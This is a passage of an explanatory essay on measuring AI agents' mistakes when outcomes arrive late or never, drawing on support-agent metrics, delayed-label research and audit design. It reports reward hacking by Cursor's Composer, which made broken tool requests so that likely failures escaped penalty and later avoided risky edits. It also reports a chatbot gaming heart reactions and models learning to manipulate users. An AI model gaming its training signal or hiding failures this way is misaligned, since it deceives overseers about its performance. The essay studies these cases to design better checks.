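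The estimate of 199 undisputed errors is rough because it comes from only 5 errors in 500 checks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, or about 65 to 460 undisputed errors, so disputes might reveal anywhere from an eighth to half of all errors. Halving that interval would take about 2,000 checks, although the company could get a more precise estimate from the same effort by checking a larger share of the riskier invoices and weighting the results to correct for this.

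A manager might prefer to compare the agent with the clerks who used to do the job, but as with agent and human merges, this shows only how much better or worse the agent is than people. Suppose the clerks' invoices led to 100 disputes per 20,000, compared with the agent's 120. The difference of 20 understates the disputes caused by the agent's mistakes, because about 50 of the clerks' disputes came from their own mistakes. If the clerks' invoices had led to 130 disputes, the difference would be minus 10, even though the agent would still have sent some customers wrong bills.

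### Customers who do not come back

Companies that use AI agents for customer support often treat a customer's silence as success. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, charges $0.99 for each resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. So a frustrated customer who leaves silently counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period.

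This correction is a later-outcome check, but it covers only one of the ways customers come back. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on Intercom's forum, points out that the correction misses a customer who emails or phones three days later, which is a form of crossover. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), Osmundsen, who works for one of Intercom's customers, asked for a report that would also count people who open a new conversation within a chosen period. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026.

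Zendesk, another maker of support software, has counted a conversation as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI check found the reply relevant. A relevant reply can still be wrong, for instance by giving the wrong deadline for a refund. In May 2026 the company began to separate "verified" resolutions, which have additional signs that the outcome was satisfactory, from "contained" ones, in which the agent handled the request without human involvement or follow-up. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that customers pay only for verified resolutions, but the headline resolution rate now includes both. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 200 are contained, the rate rises from 40% to 60% with no change in the service.

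*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often customers came back during an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned some of its support workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard questions, while other workers answered everything themselves. Across 680,676 chats, 43% of customers contacted support again about the same issue within seven days. The AI agent handled fewer than 2% of those chats, so a high return rate is normal on this platform and cannot by itself show that an agent is failing.

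For the standard questions, giving workers the agent made no clear difference to the return rate, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. When the agent finished a chat alone, ratings were 0.86 points lower than in similar chats handled by people, but customers returned about as often. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's style but got their problems solved.

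That may be right, but there are other explanations. Some dissatisfied customers may have given up instead of coming back. People had also taken over many of the chats that were going badly, which left the agent with the easier ones. The ratings are incomplete too, since customers rated only 17% of chats. Still, a company that tracked only returns would have seen no sign of a problem.

Reading the conversations can reveal errors that neither measure picks up. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts assessed 747 support interactions and found at least one consultation error in 25.9% of those in the control group and 9.3% of those handled by a newly trained agent. The company recorded no operational incidents during about five weeks of monitoring after the new agent's release. Without the expert review, it might have concluded that the agent made almost no mistakes.

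### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Machine-learning researchers call the correct answer for a case its *label*, and they have studied what happens when labels are late or missing. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe whether the label for case *k* is available at time *t* as

*O*ₖ(*t*) = [*k* + Δₖ ≤ *t*] × *A*ₖ

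The part in brackets is 1 if the label has had time to arrive and 0 otherwise. Δₖ is the label's delay. *A*ₖ is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label for the case and 0 otherwise.

If neither the delay nor the choice of which cases get labels depends on the model or the right answer, the measured error rate is out of date but not biased. It becomes biased when the model's decision affects *A*ₖ, as in the selective-testing problem. For example, a lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Prati and de Faria show that a random audit avoids this bias because the choice of cases doesn't depend on what the model did, although the sample is smaller. The same reasoning justifies checking 500 undisputed invoices.

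The delay can cause bias if some outcomes become known sooner than others. Twenty days after sending the invoices, the wholesaler has heard mostly from unhappy customers, so an error rate calculated only from invoices with a known outcome would be far too high. Counting the silent customers as satisfied would make the rate too low, as with the hospital system's incomplete figures for June.

An agent's mistake can also keep evidence of that mistake out of the records. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), language models ran the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. When a model bought too little, the shelves emptied, and the sales records didn't include the shoppers who would have bought something. The low recorded sales made the small order look about right.

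Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for outcomes the "blind period". During it, a company can still monitor whether the incoming cases have changed. In tests on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, this monitoring detected every shift in the transactions' characteristics. It failed when transactions looked the same as before but were now fraudulent. The wholesaler would have this problem if a tax rate changed and the agent kept using the old one, because the delivery records would look no different.

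An alarm based on outcomes may be useless if the outcomes take too long to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that would go off if a model's precision (positive predictive value) fell by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the model got worse when labels were immediate, but it never went off during the simulation when labels had the delays typical of mental-health outcomes, which can take months or years.

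### New versions, hidden repairs and shared flaws

An agent may have changed by the time the outcomes of its work are known. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). At that pace, an agent would go through 288 versions during the wholesaler's 60-day window.

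Old outcomes can still help test a new version. The accountant has established the right amount for 560 invoices, so the company can have each new version produce those invoices again and compare its amounts with the accountant's. This works because the correct amount doesn't depend on what the agent does. It would not work for a buying agent, because a different order on Monday changes what is in stock on Tuesday. Bansal and colleagues could replay their wholesaler from any morning with different orders only because it was a simulation.

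An agent may fix its own mistakes before anyone counts them. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) used full transcripts to study a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. In 14.3% of the steps where Claude generated code, the code contained an error that Claude's own tests later caught. Claude fixed these errors before saving the code to the project's history, so they did no harm to users and appear only in the transcripts.

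Repairs after delivery make errors harder to measure. If the wholesaler adds a second agent that finds and corrects wrong invoices overnight, disputes will fall even if the first agent makes as many errors as before. The company should therefore log each correction as an outcome event, like a dispute.

Outcomes can also depend on people who take over from the agent. At Alibaba, workers took over 65% of the chats that the AI agent had started. When the monitoring software handed over a customer who was already frustrated, customers came back 6 percentage points more often than after similar chats handled by people throughout, and workers put in less effort than after other handovers. Counting only the chats that the agent finished would leave out its worst ones. A fairer comparison keeps every case in the group where it started, whoever finished it.

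Different agents can share the same flaw. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models closely, and all nine bought 5% to 42% less produce than a simple fixed rule would have. Only three of the 16 models they tested made more money on average than the rule. Comparing the models only with each other would have made buying too little look normal. For the same reason, a company that uses one language model to check another's invoices should have a person recheck some of the invoices.

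A shared cause also makes errors less independent. If all five errors in the wholesaler's random sample came from the same misread discount, the confidence interval would understate the uncertainty in the estimate of 199, as it would for lines of code from a single repository. But these errors are easier to fix, because the company can search for every invoice with that discount.

Companies can't rely on agents to notice such problems themselves. In the simulation, customers who received less than they had ordered placed smaller orders in later weeks. The models connected falling orders with their own short deliveries in 69 of 323 simulated quarters (21.4%). They both made this connection and acted within three mornings to protect all the affected customers in only 12 quarters (3.7%). On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the fall in orders on outside demand, and it did not start protecting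 customers' orders until day 71.

### Training agents on later outcomes

A company that records outcomes can also use them to train its agent. The simplest case is forecasting. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent estimates the probability of a real future event, and the system calculates the agent's reward once the outcome is known. The agent's answer usually doesn't affect whether the event happens, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the outcome.

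Advice is harder to check, because people usually rate it before they know how it will turn out. A model can earn good ratings by making its advice sound promising. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had raters see a simulated outcome before they judged the advice. Models trained on these ratings gave more useful advice in three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. The researchers caution that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

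Bansal and colleagues used records from their simulated wholesaler to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and tested it on a business it had not seen. The trained model broke its commitments to protect customers about once per quarter, down from 5.8 times before training. The share of quarters with losses over $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance.

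The main danger is that an agent learns to prevent bad outcomes from being recorded. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases involving Composer, which Cursor trains on how users respond to its work. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. In Prati and de Faria's notation, it had learned to set *A*ₖ to 0 for its likely failures. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken requests as failures. Later, Composer began to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written.

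In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users often leave at the end of a friendly conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but too much of this training led the model to add repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A support agent rewarded whenever a customer doesn't write again could likewise learn to end conversations early. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulated experiments that models trained on user feedback could learn to manipulate users in ways that standard tests may not detect.

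If the wholesaler trained its agent to minimise disputes, the agent could succeed by undercharging everyone or by writing invoices too vague for customers to check. The random audit would catch the undercharging, provided the wholesaler kept the audit results out of the agent's training. If the wholesaler also rewarded the agent for doing well on the audit, it would need another independent check.

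### Checks that cannot wait

Rare failures can take a very long time to appear in an audit. Prati and de Faria derive a formula for how many recent cases a system must cover to be likely to include at least one labelled example of a rare type. Applied to an agent's failures, it becomes

*n* ≥ Δ + ln(1/*δ*) / (−ln(1 − *pb*))

where *n* is the number of tasks, Δ is the number of tasks the agent completes while a label is on its way, *p* is the share of tasks with the failure, *b* is the share that reviewers check at random, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of finding none. Suppose one task in 10,000 causes serious harm and reviewers check a tenth of all tasks. To have a 95% chance of finding even one case, they would have to wait for about 300,000 tasks, by which time about 30 people would have suffered the harm. Victims might complain sooner, but the company would be relying on them to do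 so.

Some harm also can't be undone. An agent might pay a supplier's money into a fraudster's account, delete the only copy of a file or send confidential records to the wrong person. Most of the checking for such actions has to happen before the agent acts. The wholesaler could use a separate, conventional program to recalculate amounts, and require a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. It could also test each new version of the agent on old cases with known answers, then try it with a few customers first. Cursor releases new versions of Composer rapidly, but still runs a set of tests on each one before users receive it.

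Human approval becomes a weaker check as the volume of work grows. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The wholesaler could test its approvers by occasionally adding fake payment requests with wrong account numbers to their queue and recording how many the approvers stop.
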